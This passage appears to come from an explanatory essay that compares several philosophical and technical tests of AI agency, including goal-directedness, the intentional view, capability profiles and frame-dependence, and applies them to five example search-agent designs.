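Everitt and colleagues first measure what a system can do and then how fully it uses that ability for a task. This separates weak motivation from weak skill, but someone still has to specify the goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this, since they treat a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. Such a score can distinguish the random loop from a working search agent, but it can't determine which of several similar goals the agent has.

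### Acting for reasons

Many philosophers hold an intentional view of agency, in which an agent acts for reasons that come from its beliefs and desires. AI systems aren't known to have beliefs or desires, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these systems lack what genuine agency requires. This supports their case against fully autonomous AI, because they see no established philosophical benefit of "agency" to weigh against the risks.

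None of the five test systems clearly passes. The random loop has the weakest claim, since nothing it reads gives it a reason to choose one search over another. The reason-and-act loop seems to have a stronger claim. In the opera house run, the model rejected 2011 after noting that Utzon graduated in 1942, and a person who wrote that would be giving a reason.

The written thought may not have caused the next action. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can be plausible without matching the computation behind its output. An experimenter could test this by changing "1942" to "2015" in the thought and seeing whether the model then accepts 2011. If it does, the date functions as a reason, but that doesn't establish that the model believes anything.

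Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is also a little stronger than their evidence. If nobody knows whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, that is a reason to be unsure rather than to conclude that they have none.

The answer also depends on which theory of agency is right. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes two alternatives to the intentional view. In the first, a spontaneous act such as jumping up to dance can be agency without prior intention. In the second, the highest form of agency requires reflecting on one's own desires, as when someone decides not to let anxiety control their eating.

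MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's position that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. If Dennett is right, the intentional view largely reduces to the goal-directedness test, and a good search agent could pass it. But if having a belief requires more than predictive usefulness, behaviour alone can't settle whether the agent has beliefs.

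### Profiles instead of a verdict

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require human-like mental states. They rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (causal effect on an environment), goal complexity and generality. These are four of their ratings:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
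| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Effects on the outside world can also serve as a criterion by themselves, as in the definition of agency as operational reach.

The single-pass pipeline and the reason-and-act loop would probably get the same ratings for efficacy and generality, because they search the same collection and answer the same users. They would differ more in goal complexity. The pipeline pursues one goal directly (level 1), whereas the loop can divide a question into subgoals (level 3), such as finding the architect and the school.

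A profile is useful to a regulator because it shows what changed when a developer added a tool. It doesn't determine whether a system is an agent, and it gives no rule for comparing a system with high autonomy and low efficacy to one with low autonomy and high efficacy. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require an agent, at minimum, to pursue a goal and be able to influence its environment. The random loop's search choices don't meet the goal condition.

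### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on the observer's choices. It starts from a common definition of agency with four conditions, each of which requires such a choice. The table applies these conditions to search systems.

| Condition | What the observer has to decide |
|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | Whether it is the model alone, the model and harness, or both together with the designer |
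| It is the source of its actions | Whether the cause of a search is the model's request or the code that runs it |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful, since almost any behaviour fits some goal |
| It adapts | Whether any change in output counts, or only a change in the policy |

An observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C as having the goal of 20°C. Kenton and colleagues agree that the results of their procedure depend on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves out a decision but includes its immediate effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions.

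Abel and colleagues call the choices of boundary and standard for adaptation arbitrary, but in practice some are much more useful than others. Someone debugging a harness should draw the boundary between the harness and the model, while someone deciding whether to trust a product should put both inside it. Once the boundary and the standard are fixed, the difference between the random loop and the reason-and-act loop is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames to later work.

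### Where the model ends

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* is about the boundary between the model and the harness. It calls this boundary the Cartesian cut, after René Descartes, who separated mind from body.

Designers can move functions such as memory, retries and stopping between the model and the harness. The enforced-stop loop puts part of the stopping decision in the harness. Training a model to avoid needless searches, as SAAS does, moves that decision into the model. *The Cartesian Cut* predicts that more functions will move this way as developers train models on the results of the models' own actions. Such training can make a system less sensitive to harness details such as prompt format, but it gives people fewer ways to control the system from outside.

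Companies increasingly sell the model and harness together, so a user may not be able to tell which one determines when the system stops.

Where the boundary is drawn can also change a goal-directedness score. Suppose a source has failed permanently and the enforced-stop loop answers after five useless results. Always answering at that point instead of continuing to search scores 0.69 for the system as a whole but zero for the model alone, because the harness has left the model only one option.

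### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes that the reason-and-act loop has a capable model, and that the right next query varies from one question to another.

| Criterion | Single-pass pipeline | Threshold loop | Reason-and-act loop | Enforced-stop loop | Random loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the next step, read literally | No | No | Yes | Yes, with slightly less control | Yes |
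| Causal adaptation, during a run | No | No | Yes, for decisions that respond to the change | Yes, except for the forced stop | No |
| Causal adaptation, including the creation process | Yes, if the designer would have built it differently | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Functional agency | Very low | Low, like a thermostat | Moderate | Moderate | None in its choice of searches |
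| Goal-directedness | Near zero | Some | High | High | Zero |
| Intention and reasons | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | No |

The control test gives the same result as most of the other tests for the single-pass pipeline and the reason-and-act loop. The exceptions are the intentional view, under which neither system is an agent, and the version of causal adaptation that includes the designer, under which both can be.

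The tests disagree most clearly about the random loop, which passes only the literal control test. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) excludes it by requiring a goal as well as control: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". For Foster, an agent works out its course of action while it runs, instead of following one that a developer specified. The threshold loop fails this test because its designer wrote the rule for searching, and the random loop fails because its searches serve no goal.

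The enforced-stop loop separates control from goal-directedness in a different way. The stop rule takes control away from the model, but it can make the system as a whole more goal-directed if a source has permanently failed, or less goal-directed if the source is about to recover.
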